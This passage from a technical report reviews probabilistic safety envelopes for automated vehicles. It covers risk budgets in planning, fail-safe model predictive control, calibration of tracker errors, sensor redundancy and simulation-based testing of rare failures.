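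*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a budget can go wrong. In its example, a rover can take either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause damage with a cost of 10. The expected cost must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The rover should then take tunnel B, which is free of rocks, but the best plan under the budget still sends it into tunnel A. The budget allows this because the expected cost is only 2 when the sensor reports no rocks, and the average of 8 and 2 is exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", because in half of all cases the rover enters a tunnel whose expected cost is already above the limit, while the plan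 still meets the limit on average.

The same could happen in a merge. Suppose half of all drivers make room, which leads to a violation share of 0.05, and the other half close the gap, which leads to a share of 0.35. The average is 0.2, so a plan with β = 0.2 may continue the merge even after the driver behind has closed the gap.

Ho and colleagues solve this by applying the limit again at every later belief, so that the cost so far plus the expected future cost must always stay within the original limit. Under this rule, the rover takes tunnel B after a bad reading, and the ego vehicle breaks off the merge when the gap closes. The rule also removes the need for random choices, because if any plan satisfies the limit, at least one of the best plans is deterministic.

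Replanning at every step, as Bernhard and Knoll's vehicle does, helps only partly. The new plan accounts for the closed gap, but the original decision to start the merge was based on completing it. If the original plan had included breaking off the merge, the planner might have chosen a different gap.

Replanning also resets the allowed violation time. With β = 0.1, an 11 s plan may include 1.1 s of violation. The vehicle could schedule all of this at the beginning, carry out the first 0.2 s, and then make a new plan that again begins with 1.1 s of violation. Every plan would meet the limit while the vehicle remained in violation. Bernhard argues that a limit on the share of time in violation needs no adjustment for past violations. In the simulations, the average did match the limit when β was low, but the rule does not guarantee this.

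Random choices have a similar weakness. In the example with a 25% probability of merging, a vehicle that draws again every 0.2 s in an unchanged situation has a 76% chance of starting the merge within one second. Each draw has an average risk of 0.2, but the vehicle will probably soon be merging, which has a risk of 0.5.

Bernhard also suggests combining the two approaches. A probabilistic envelope would first remove actions that are too risky given the estimation errors, and the planner would then use its budget for the uncertain behaviour of other drivers. Suppose the applied envelope is too small at most 5% of the time, and the vehicle is inside it at most 10% of the time. The vehicle can violate the true envelope only when at least one of these conditions holds, so the union bound limits violations to 15% of driving time.

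## Measured effects on safety and progress

An envelope that keeps the ego vehicle far from everyone else will prevent collisions, but the vehicle may never complete a merge. Studies of probabilistic envelopes therefore have to measure progress as well as safety. Many do, but it is often unclear whether a gain comes from allowing for errors in estimated positions and speeds, from a better model of other drivers, or from a better planner.

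### The 2022 merging simulation

Bernhard and colleagues compared their probabilistic version of RSS with several other safety architectures in a simulated highway merge. They conclude that it lets engineers adjust safety and performance according to the chosen risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty.

They used BARK, a simulator developed at the research institute fortiss, and according to Bernhard they extended it to simulate perception errors. In *BARK-Verify*, a fortiss project from late 2020, researchers had looked for scenarios in which RSS, used as a safety layer, leads to a collision or keeps the vehicle from reaching its goal in time. A probabilistic envelope makes collisions less likely but makes the vehicle more likely to miss its goal or reach it late.

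The merge at 40 km/h from the section on driving time shows how large this effect can be. With exact positions and speeds, the gap in the traffic had to be about 21 m. Now suppose the ego vehicle only estimates the cars in front and behind, with the errors of the running example (standard deviations of 1 m and 1 m/s), and divides β equally between them. β applies to a single instant, and the table gives the gap the ego vehicle needs:

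| β | Errors of 1 m and 1 m/s | Errors half that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 m | 24 m |
| 0.05 | 32 m | 26 m |
| 0.001 | 40 m | 30 m |

In Bernhard and Knoll's simulated traffic, the other cars started 15 to 30 m apart. With the larger errors and β = 0.05, none of those gaps would be long enough until another driver made room. Halving the errors would make the longest gaps usable. Better sensing can therefore improve progress here about as much as a much looser threshold can.

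The merging simulation is evidence about the envelope alone, since Bernhard leaves its combination with the time-budget planner to future work.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

A fixed margin can also be adjusted, so adjustability doesn't make a probabilistic envelope better than a simpler one. Suppose the standard deviation of the lead car's speed in the running example is 0.5 m/s in clear conditions and 2 m/s when there is spray on the road, and each condition occurs half of the time. The buffer for β = 0.05 is then 2.6 m in clear conditions and 8.4 m in spray, or 5.5 m on average.

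The probabilistic envelope is on average 9.8 m smaller than a cautious fixed margin of 15.3 m, which is three standard deviations in spray. However, the envelope is too small 5% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the fixed margin. A fixed margin that was also too small 5% of the time would be 6.5 m. Accepting more violations therefore accounts for 8.8 m of the reduction, and adjusting the margin to the quality of the estimates accounts for only 1.0 m.

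At β = 0.001, that second part grows to 4.3 m. It would disappear if the errors were always the same size, because the probabilistic buffer would then be a fixed margin.

Two methods can be compared fairly by tuning them to the same rate of collisions or violations and comparing their progress, or by tuning them to the same progress and comparing their collisions. If one method is better on both measures, no tuning is necessary.

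Collisions are often too rare for equal collision counts to show that two methods are equally safe. If one violation in 1,000 leads to a collision, as Bernhard assumed for illustration, violation rates of 5% and 0.07% would both usually produce no collisions in several hundred runs, although the first is more than 70 times the second. Counting violations of the true envelope would reveal the difference, and a simulator can count them because it has the road users' actual positions and speeds.

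In their platoon simulation, Groß and colleagues kept safety equal by requiring the supervisor and the margin selector to meet the same accepted probability of violation. In their analysis of detection errors, Fränzle and Hein also fix the level of safety first and then maximise progress.

### An optimistic planner with a fail-safe check

Model predictive control is a planning method in which a vehicle plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. In the stochastic version, the plan has to satisfy chance constraints. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, combine such a planner with a worst-case check. Both parts look two seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 s, and each cycle works as follows:

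1. The stochastic planner assumes that every other car continues its present manoeuvre, with normally distributed deviations, and plans an efficient trajectory.
2. The fail-safe planner starts from where the first step of that trajectory would leave the ego vehicle. It looks for a way to avoid everything the other cars could do within the traffic rules, ending in a state from which the ego vehicle can safely brake to a standstill in its lane.
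3. If it finds one, the ego vehicle carries out the first step of the stochastic plan.
4. If the stochastic planner has no solution, the ego vehicle follows a fail-safe plan from its present position. If the fail-safe planner has none either, the ego vehicle continues with the last plan that passed.

The paper uses β for the probability that the constraint holds at each predicted instant, so its β = 0.8 corresponds to β = 0.2 in this report.

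The stochastic and fail-safe planners allow for very different amounts of movement by other cars. With the noise values in the paper, the standard deviation of another car's predicted position along the road is about 0.4 m after two seconds. The chance constraint adds about 0.7 m for β = 0.2 and about 1.5 m for β = 0.001. The fail-safe planner has to allow for braking at 9 m/s², which after two seconds puts a car 18 m behind where it would otherwise be. Even at the strictest threshold, the stochastic planner treats such an emergency stop as practically impossible.

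Brüdigam and colleagues tested the combination on a simulated three-lane motorway with five other cars. The ego vehicle wanted to drive at 27 m/s and came up behind slower cars travelling at 20 m/s. In the regular scenario, all other cars kept their speeds and lanes. In the emergency scenario, a car in the left lane braked to a halt, and the car behind it swerved into the middle lane just as the ego vehicle was about to use that lane to overtake. The table gives the total cost of each drive, which rises with deviations from the target speed and with strong or abrupt control inputs:

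| | Stochastic planner alone | Fail-safe planner alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular scenario | same drive as the combination | 40,300 | 11.32 |
| Emergency scenario | collision | 42,800 | 33,400 |

In the regular scenario, every step of the stochastic plan passed the check, so the check did not reduce progress. The ego vehicle changed lanes twice and kept its speed. With the fail-safe planner alone, it never overtook.

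The more than 3,000-fold difference between the two costs exaggerates the benefit, because a car at its target speed has almost no cost. A car that stays behind the slower one drives at 20 m/s instead of 27 m/s, which is about a quarter slower. Brüdigam and colleagues also wrote the fail-safe planner's constraints so that it doesn't start to overtake, which keeps it simple but makes it a weak baseline for progress.

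In the emergency scenario, the stochastic planner alone moved towards the middle lane because it assigned a low probability to the other car's lane change. It then ran out of permitted actions and hit that car. With the combination, the ego vehicle started the same manoeuvre, switched to fail-safe plans for five steps and returned to the right lane. When the stochastic planner planned to overtake again, the check rejected the plan because the other car was still too close. The ego vehicle overtook later. Both the combination and the fail-safe planner avoided a collision, and the combination's cost was 22% lower than the fail-safe planner's, although this comparison rests on one scenario.

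Changing β had no clear effect. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.001, the cost in the regular scenario stayed between 11.21 and 11.58 and didn't rise steadily as the threshold became stricter. The paper gives both 11.32 and 11.21 for β = 0.2, a difference of almost a third of that range. The threshold changes the allowance by less than a metre, so a large effect would have been surprising.

Brüdigam and colleagues also ran the combination 1,000 times from random starting positions, for 25 s each, without a collision. They did not compare these runs with a baseline. The other cars held their speed and lane throughout, so the runs tested whether the method can handle many traffic layouts but did not test it in emergencies.

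Errors in the measured states had little effect. The sensor noise was 0.25 m in position and 0.03 m/s in speed, which would change the margin in the running example by only about 0.3 m. The speed noise was far below the mean errors that Xie and colleagues measured with radar. The fail-safe planner treats the noise as strictly bounded. The gain therefore comes from the planner's design, which lets the ego vehicle act on the most likely behaviour of other drivers while keeping an escape route for the worst case.

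This safety guarantee requires that other drivers obey the traffic rules, that the ego vehicle can brake at least as hard as they can, and that there is enough computing time. In the regular scenario, the two calculations took an average of 0.11 s and 0.15 s, which together exceed the 0.2 s step. Brüdigam and colleagues expect other solvers to be faster. If a calculation is late, the software treats it as having no solution, and the ego vehicle can continue with its last verified plan.

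### Gains from modelling state error

Among the newer simulations, the closest match to a probabilistic envelope is the safety filter for a pursuit game in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026). The filter is based on the set of states in which a collision may be unavoidable if the opponent makes the worst possible moves. Such sets usually treat the state as exact, but this one tracks the estimation error together with the state, so the unsafe region grows with the uncertainty.

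The test used Air3D, a standard problem in which one vehicle tries to evade another. The evader headed north and the filter took over only when necessary. The pursuer had exact information and turned in the worst possible direction. The researchers compared five alternatives:

- no filter
- the ordinary set, which trusts the estimate
- the ordinary set with a constant margin, based on either the usual or the maximum estimation error
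- the estimation-aware set
- a barrier function that works with a probability distribution over states

The simulations covered 7,500 encounters of 5 s for each filter and each level of initial uncertainty. Collisions occurred in 28.0% of encounters without a filter at an initial variance of 0.025, and in 2.5% of encounters with the estimation-aware filter at an initial variance of 0.001. Because the encounters with the filter started with much better estimates, the difference between these rates doesn't measure the filter's benefit.

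The estimation-aware filter intervened in 91% to 100% of encounters, which the researchers attribute to deliberately large sensor noise and a worst-case treatment of each new measurement. A filter that almost always intervenes should prevent many collisions. The constant margins are therefore the most useful baselines, because they test whether simply enlarging the ordinary set would work as well. A conclusive comparison would require tuning the margin until it led to interventions as often as the estimation-aware filter did.

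In a second example, with a simulated quadrotor, the estimation-aware filter intervened at a moment when the ordinary filter did not. The quadrotor's estimated position was inside the estimation-aware filter's larger unsafe set but still outside the ordinary filter's. The difference between the two filters came entirely from modelling state error.

A filter that assumes the largest possible error can leave a robot stuck in a narrow passage even when a safe path exists. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025) addresses this with a barrier function that adapts to confidence in the state estimate. It was up to 68.5% less conservative than a baseline that assumes the worst-case error, and still had no collisions. This gain comes from modelling state error, and the comparison is appropriate because it measures progress between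 methods with equal collisions. However, 68.5% is the best case, and two methods without collisions can still have very different violation rates. The robots were also moving through narrow passages rather than traffic.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, present a planner that accounts for uncertainty in both the vehicle's own position and the movements of obstacles. It samples many possible control sequences and favours those that score best on its objective. It handles errors in the estimated position by following a few carefully chosen starting states, and obstacle movements by random sampling. In highly cluttered simulations, its navigation success rate was nearly 28% better than that of established planners of the same family, and its travel times were the lowest.

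An improvement in both success rate and travel time is convincing without tuning, but a success rate usually counts both collisions and getting stuck as failures. Serfling and colleagues emphasise that their planner becomes cautious without getting stuck, so some of the gain may be in progress rather than safety. The baselines also used random sampling to handle uncertainty, so the comparison is between probabilistic planners. It doesn't measure the advantage over a worst-case or dynamics-only envelope, or separate the effect of position errors from that of better obstacle predictions.

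Removing one source of uncertainty at a time would separate their effects. Xu and colleagues did this for their intersection pipeline and found that ignoring the errors in both cars' positions raised the collision rate from 0% to 5%.

### Gains from modelling behaviour

Several recent planners account for state errors, but most of their advantage comes from other parts of their design. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat the error in another car's position and speed as strictly bounded. They start the car's reachable set from all the states within that bound, but reduce the range of actions they expect from its driver.

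Their software records the accelerations of each nearby car and fits the smallest ellipse that contains them. The reachable set then includes only movements with accelerations inside this ellipse. If a car accelerates in a way that falls outside the ellipse, the software enlarges it. The planner optimises two trajectories together, one for normal progress and one that stays safe for the whole reachable set. Yang and colleagues say that planners with a separate backup can make the ride uncomfortable when they suddenly switch to it. Brüdigam and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their emergency manoeuvre, which needed fairly large steering angles.

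Yang and colleagues found that their method significantly improved efficiency and comfort while maintaining safety, both in highway and city simulations and in hardware experiments. In the running example, if a behaviour model like theirs let the software expect the lead car to brake at no more than 3 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the required gap under the corrected RSS formula would fall from 55 m to 17 m. Perfect sensing would save much less, because the 5% buffer for state errors is only 4.4 m.

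A driver who has braked gently so far may suddenly brake hard. The software enlarges the ellipse only after observing this, when the ego vehicle may already be too close. Yang and colleagues note that their method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial data include the hardest possible manoeuvres. But updates only enlarge the ellipse, so a planner that starts with the worst case never gets the shorter gaps. The efficiency gain therefore depends on assuming that drivers won't suddenly exceed a smaller initial set.

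The November 2026 cruise-control study achieved a similar gain by using a conformal bound instead of assuming that the lead car brakes as hard as possible. Bernhard and Knoll's time-budget planner also outperformed its baselines by modelling how drivers behave, but the drivers' positions and speeds were known exactly.

### Gains from the planner

*RADIUS* (2023) is an earlier planner that lets the user set a limit on the risk of collision. It computes reachable sets for many trajectories in advance. While driving, it calculates an upper bound on a trajectory's collision risk and accepts the trajectory only if that bound is within the limit. The obstacle's uncertainty need not follow a normal distribution. In simulated driving scenarios, RADIUS consistently outperformed chance-constrained and deterministic methods. Because it differs from those methods in its trajectories, risk calculation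 and error model, this result supports the complete planner more than any single part of it.

*RADIUS* limits collisions instead of envelope violations, so a comparison with a probabilistic envelope would have to use measured collisions, not equal thresholds.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty in the driving policy, a neural network trained by trial and error. Several networks predict the range of outcomes of an action. If their predictions disagree or include very bad outcomes, a barrier function restricts the action more strictly. The framework outperformed other learning-based methods at simulated intersections without traffic lights, including in unusual situations. However, the predictions can agree even when another car's estimated position is wrong, so the barrier function may not respond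 to that error.

A car can also make more progress by getting better information when it matters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, describe a car that can query a large vision-language model in the cloud about an unclear object. The query takes time, so the software first constructs several plausible versions of the scene and plans a trajectory for each. It queries the model only if the expected improvement in the plan from knowing the right version is large enough. This resembles the PURSS test for whether a perception error matters.

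In the driving simulator CARLA, this method halved unnecessary requests for help compared with asking at fixed intervals. It also raised the navigation success rate by more than 6% and cut the time to finish by up to 26.2% in scenes with moving obstacles. The car also enlarges obstacles according to the uncertainty in their positions, but these results don't measure the benefit of doing so, because the comparison is about when the car asks for help.

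### Between trusting the estimate and assuming the worst

In the running example, an envelope that treats the estimate as exact requires a gap of 55.4 m. The probabilistic envelope requires 59.8 m at β = 0.05, and a fixed margin for errors of up to four standard deviations requires 66.1 m. The probabilistic envelope should therefore have fewer violations but slower progress than the envelope that treats the estimate as exact, and more violations but better progress than the fixed margin. A study that uses only one of these baselines can make the same envelope look mainly safer or mainly more efficient, depending on which it uses.

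The table places each method on this scale by how it treats errors in other road users' states, except where the uncertainty is about the vehicle's own state. The last column shows whether the reported results compare methods at equal safety, compare them at equal progress, or show an improvement in both.

| Study | Treatment of state error | Main source of the gain | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
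| Bernhard and colleagues | between the two ends, set by β | state error | adjustable trade-off reported |
| Brüdigam and colleagues | worst case in the final check | planner and behaviour model | equal safety in one emergency scenario |
| *Estimation-Aware Reachability* | larger than trusting the estimate, close to worst case | state error | not between the two collision rates above |
| Van Dolderen | less cautious than worst case (robot's own state) | state error | equal collisions (none), then progress |
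| Serfling and colleagues | between the two ends (vehicle's own position) | state error, predictions and planner combined | better success and travel time |
| Yang and colleagues | worst case within a fixed bound | behaviour model and planner | safety maintained, better efficiency |
| Chen and colleagues | between the two ends | timing of requests for information | better success and finish time |

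## Whether the stated probability can be trusted

In the running example, the tracker reports standard deviations of 1 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the lead car's speed, which gives a buffer of 8.3 m for β = 0.001 at a single instant. If the real standard deviations are twice as large, 8.3 m covers only 1.55 standard deviations of the margin instead of 3.09. An ego vehicle at the edge of this envelope would be in violation about 6% of the time, roughly 60 times the stated 0.1%.

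The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its last column uses Chebyshev's inequality, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies to the safety margins around other vehicles' expected paths. Under this inequality, the probability of an error of more than $k$ standard deviations is at most $1/k^2$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

| Stated β (one instant) | Real frequency if the spread is double | Upper limit if the spread is right but the shape is unknown |
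|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9% | 4.4% |

The strictest threshold is wrong by the largest factor, almost 9,000, but it still gives the fewest violations. Even a 6% violation rate is far better than the 50% of a dynamics-only envelope. Lowering β therefore makes the vehicle safer even when the error model is wrong, but the value of β can't be used in a safety calculation until someone has checked the model.

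### Why a tracker may understate its errors

A Kalman filter calculates its variance from noise levels that engineers set in advance. The measurements themselves play no part in that calculation. In the update that produced the 62 m estimate, the filter combined a prediction with a variance of 4 m² and a measurement with a variance of 4/3 m², and reported a variance of 1 m². Suppose that the sensor's real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, perhaps because of rain. The filter still gives the measurement a weight of 0.75, so the real variance of the gap is

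$$0.25^2 \times 4 + 0.75^2 \times \tfrac{16}{3} = 3.25 \text{ m}^2$$

The real standard deviation is 1.8 m, but the filter still reports 1 m.

Engineers can detect this by comparing each measurement with the prediction made before it. The differences should have a standard deviation of 2.3 m, but here it would be 3.1 m. The comparison doesn't reveal a constant error, because the prediction comes from earlier measurements that contain the same error. If the tracker always overestimates the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, the true margin is about 2.5 m smaller than calculated. The violation frequency for β = 0.001 then rises to 1.5%, even though the reported spread is correct.

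Averages can also hide poor calibration in some conditions. If the spread doubles in 2% of driving, the standard deviation over all driving rises by only 3%, which looks like good calibration. The overall violation frequency, however, more than doubles, to 0.22%, and over half of the violations are concentrated in that 2%. If heavy spray doubled the spread for ten minutes, an ego vehicle driving at the edge of the envelope would spend about 37 s in violation instead of 0.6 s.

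In the 2026 radar measurements by Xie and colleagues, 82% of single-scan errors were within 2 m/s, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 m/s if the errors are normally distributed. If the tracker reported 1 m/s instead, β = 0.001 would mean a real frequency of 1.6%, and the heavy tails in the measured errors would probably raise it further. Combining scans reduces the errors, so this example is pessimistic for a tracker that has followed a car for some time, but more realistic for a car that has just cut in.

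### Proofs for small operating regions

Koopman and colleagues keep distributions out of the RSS formula to preserve its value as a proof. They point out that any series of measurements has some probability of being wildly wrong, which filtering can reduce but not eliminate. Because a car has to react quickly, it may not have time to take enough extra measurements to reach a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the formula uses a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, the proof looks complete even though one of its premises may be false.

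They instead propose using the small operating regions described earlier, each with its own RSS proof. A region can be as narrow as 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and engineers can reproduce its worst case on a test track. Probability is involved only when the software decides which region the vehicle is in.

The software can choose a region using clues that don't belong in a braking formula. If a ball rolls into the street, the software switches to a region with very low speeds because a child may follow. When the temperature is near freezing, it switches to a region that allows for ice before the vehicle reaches a bridge, even if no sensor has detected any. Messages from other vehicles may be wrong, so the software uses them to help choose a region but doesn't treat them as facts. If conditions fall outside every region, the vehicle usually stops.

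Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this does not eliminate uncertainty, and they leave the mathematics of choosing a region to future work. Choosing the wrong region can be much worse than misestimating a speed. In their calculations for two cars at 25 m/s, where the lead car can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 g, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 40.5 m if it can brake at 0.6 g or more, but up to 100.1 m if it can brake at only 0.3 to 0.4 g. If the software assumes a dry road when the road is slippery, the gap could be about 60 m too short. By comparison, the largest buffer for state errors in the running example, at β = 10⁻⁶, was 12.8 m.

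The measured gap and speeds remain uncertain too. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a practical system would also divide speeds into ranges. Suppose one range for the lead car is 18 to 22 m/s. RSS requires 60.1 m for the slowest car in that range, and the proof also holds for the faster ones. But if the tracker estimates 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, there is a 2.3% chance that the lead car is slower than 18 m/s, in which case the proof doesn't apply. A probabilistic envelope with β = 0.023 for the speed error also requires 60.1 m, so the two methods fail equally often.

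The regions do separate the proven part of the argument from the probabilistic part. The probabilistic envelope keeps some of that separation because it applies the ordinary RSS formula to each possible state. Even the dynamics-only proof has a premise that is only usually true. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake at more than 1 g, but that some cars on the road probably can. The objection is a good reason not to call a probabilistic envelope a proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to use one, provided that β is stated openly and has been tested.

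### Rare behaviour by other drivers

Calibration is harder for planners that predict how other drivers will move. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick fitted several kinds of model to drone recordings of traffic on German motorways and counted how often real cars left the band that the model predicted for a given probability.

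The prediction task was easier than it would be on the road. Each test car had close counterparts in the training data, the model was given the driver's intended lane, and the prediction covered only two seconds. Even so, a normal distribution was accurate only for probability thresholds of about 0.01 and above. Below that, the predicted probabilities of rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions were no more accurate.

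Cheng and his co-authors also tested the normal model on artificial data. It predicted rare events well when the data were normally distributed. When they added uneven noise, violations were about ten times as frequent as predicted, and more training data didn't help because the model still assumed the wrong distribution shape.

A model that takes its limits directly from the data doesn't have to assume the shape of the distribution, but it needs enough rare events to learn from. The smallest probability threshold that Cheng and colleagues could predict accurately fell in proportion to the amount of data. Extending that trend to 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the USA drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

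They consider 10⁻⁸ necessary because even a small probability of a safety violation adds up over time. A car with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each ten-second period would have a violation about every three hours. They estimate that the corresponding probability of a violation for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷, whereas the methods they reviewed used thresholds of 0.001 or higher.

Later methods have changed the assumptions more than they have reduced the amount of data needed. Conformal bounds, for example, hold for any error distribution but still need about a million recorded errors for β = 10⁻⁶.

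These results don't directly affect an envelope that covers only errors in the present state, since RSS assumes a limit on how hard the lead car brakes instead of predicting it. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers handle the rarest behaviour by writing down rules that drivers can be expected to obey, for example that nobody pretends to yield to a merging car and then speeds up to hit it, and use learned models for the rest.

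### Road users without an estimate

β covers only road users in the object list. A sensor failure can empty that list. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tests two end-to-end driving networks under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor lighting and failed cameras. When cameras failed, the network UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 reported objects that weren't there. An envelope calculated from UniAD's empty list would require no distance from anyone, and one based on ST-P3's list could make the car brake for nothing.

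The thesis also trains a separate model to recognise when such a network has become less safe. This model still worked in milder conditions than those it was trained on but failed badly in more severe ones, so a monitor trained only on light rain may be useless in a storm.

Some road users are hidden even from perfect sensors. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) limit the risk from pedestrians who may step out from behind an obstacle. Their software simulates many approaches to a junction. In each run, the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view, then brakes hard. The share of runs without a collision is the estimated probability of safety for the car's starting position and speed. If this probability falls below the required level, the car must choose an action that raises it again. In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, the car stayed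 safe without becoming too cautious.

The probability here comes from a model of how pedestrians behave, because there is no measurement whose error could be used instead. Suppose the model assumes a pedestrian steps out at one junction in 1,000, but near a school it happens at one in 50. The real risk near the school is then about 20 times the calculated risk, however good the sensors are.

### How much driving a test needs

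The obvious test of a stated probability is to drive and count failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a short lemma about what this can show. If an event has probability $p$ per hour and engineers test for $1/p$ hours, the probability of seeing no event is

$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.14$$

For small $p$, the actual value is about 0.37. A car that crashes once in a million hours on average therefore has a 37% chance of completing a million-hour test without a crash, which is the same result a car that never crashes would get. To rule out such a crash rate with 95% confidence, the car has to drive about three million hours without a crash.

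Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours. They want self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer, with a fatal accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing this takes at least a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles at 30 mph. The test would have to start again after every change to the planning software, because any change could introduce a new fault.

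Envelope violations are much easier to test than crashes because they are more frequent. If each error lasts about five seconds, engineers get one independent error every five seconds. For β = 0.001, they need about 3,000 independent errors without a violation to be 95% confident. Collecting these takes just over four hours at the edge of the envelope, with a reference system that measures the true state. For β = 10⁻⁶, it takes about 4,200 hours. These figures apply to one set of conditions and one version of the software, but a test fleet could collect that much data. Engineers would still have to relate the frequency of violations to crashes.

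### Redundant sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hope to reach 10⁻⁹ with much less data by using three independent perception systems, for example based on cameras, radar and lidar. Each system classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it.

The calculation needs the failures to be nearly independent. Two systems may fail together at most $c$ times as often as they would if their failures were fully independent. If each system has a probability of at most $p$ of missing a danger, and the same limit for reporting a false one, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most

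$$6\,c\,p^2$$

With $c$ = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires $p$ to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Each system can therefore fail as often as about once in 77,000 hours, and engineers can test that rate with around 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹.

A small number of shared failures would undermine this. Suppose that each system misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, and that 1% of those misses are due to heavy snow that affects all three at once. The majority then misses a danger at least once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate. The formula still gives a correct limit if $c$ is set to about 1,000, but the engineers would have to know about the snow to choose that value. To measure $c$ directly, they would have to count how often two systems fail together, which happens only about once in 10 billion hours if the systems are independent. The data saving therefore depends on an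 assumption that the smaller dataset can't confirm.

The case for near-independence therefore rests on how the sensors physically work. Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects that rarely confuse a camera can mislead it. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the camera is more likely to miss an object and the lidar to report one that isn't there. They also expect the car to slow down in fog. Cheng and colleagues also think independence may be a fair assumption for sensors, though not for predictions of human behaviour.

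Redundancy doesn't correct poor calibration. Suppose three independent sensors each check the gap with β = 0.001. At the edge of the envelope, the majority should wrongly approve the gap about three times in a million. If all three report half their true spread, each is wrong 6% of the time, and the majority is wrong 1.1% of the time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect errors in measured positions and speeds to matter less than missed objects, because driving comfortably usually keeps the car well away from unsafe distances. That is reasonable on an open road, but a planner that uses β to fit into short gaps will be at the edge of its envelope much more often, so these errors will matter more.

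### Simulating rare failures

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in simulation than on the road and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the probability of a crash is one in a million, and the simulator raises it to one half. If each crash is half a million times as likely as it should be, it counts as two millionths of a crash. With 50 crashes in 100 runs, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 billion runs to estimate that probability to within 1%.

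In Innes and Ramamoorthy's test, a car followed another at 70 km/h from 15 m behind and had to stop when the front car braked. Simulated camera images look too artificial for testing a real obstacle detector, so they replaced the detector with a perception error model. This small neural network predicts whether the real detector would detect a vehicle, based on the vehicle's type, position, orientation and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 objects in real traffic images.

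The method ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, it adjusted the odds of a missed detection to favour the runs that came closest to a crash. It counted a crash if the cars came within 2 m of each other.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time | 77 in 100 runs | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 in 100 runs | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

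Making the detector miss half the time produced the most crashes, but those crashes would almost never happen. Adaptive sampling found more likely ones, such as those where the detector misses the front car only at the distances that matter. The simpler method's estimate was too low by more than 30 orders of magnitude, even though it was based on 77 crashes.

The adaptive estimate is only as accurate as the error model, which treats misses in successive images as independent given the vehicle's type, position, orientation and visibility. But a detector can keep missing a vehicle for other reasons. If it misses one car in a million in every image because of the car's unusual shape or the light, the crash probability is about 10⁻⁶, which is 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model omits weather, time of day and reflections from the road, and that it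 can't represent phantom objects.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to simulation on the more general ground that a simulator may match reality for one planner but not for the next. If a new planner occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, a simulator that doesn't model their confusion won't show the resulting crashes.

Despite both objections, adaptive sampling is still useful for finding dangerous sequences of errors and comparing designs. For a probabilistic envelope, the same method could be used to find violations of the true envelope instead of crashes. The error model would then have to include how long errors last and how they depend on the weather.

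### From violation to injury

Bernhard and colleagues end their 2022 paper by outlining how engineers could use a vehicle's envelope violation risk to argue formally that it is safe. The argument could start from RSS because, if its other assumptions hold, the probability that a collision begins cannot exceed the probability of an earlier violation.

That limit is far too loose by itself. To convert it to a fatality rate, engineers need several more numbers. In the earlier example with β = 0.001, hard braking by the lead car coincided with a violation once in 100,000 hours. Suppose only one in ten of these cases leads to a collision, because the ego vehicle can usually brake harder than RSS assumes, and one in 1,000 of those collisions is fatal.

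The result is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which equals the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set. Of these numbers, only β comes from the envelope. If the tracker's stated spread is half the true value, the result rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

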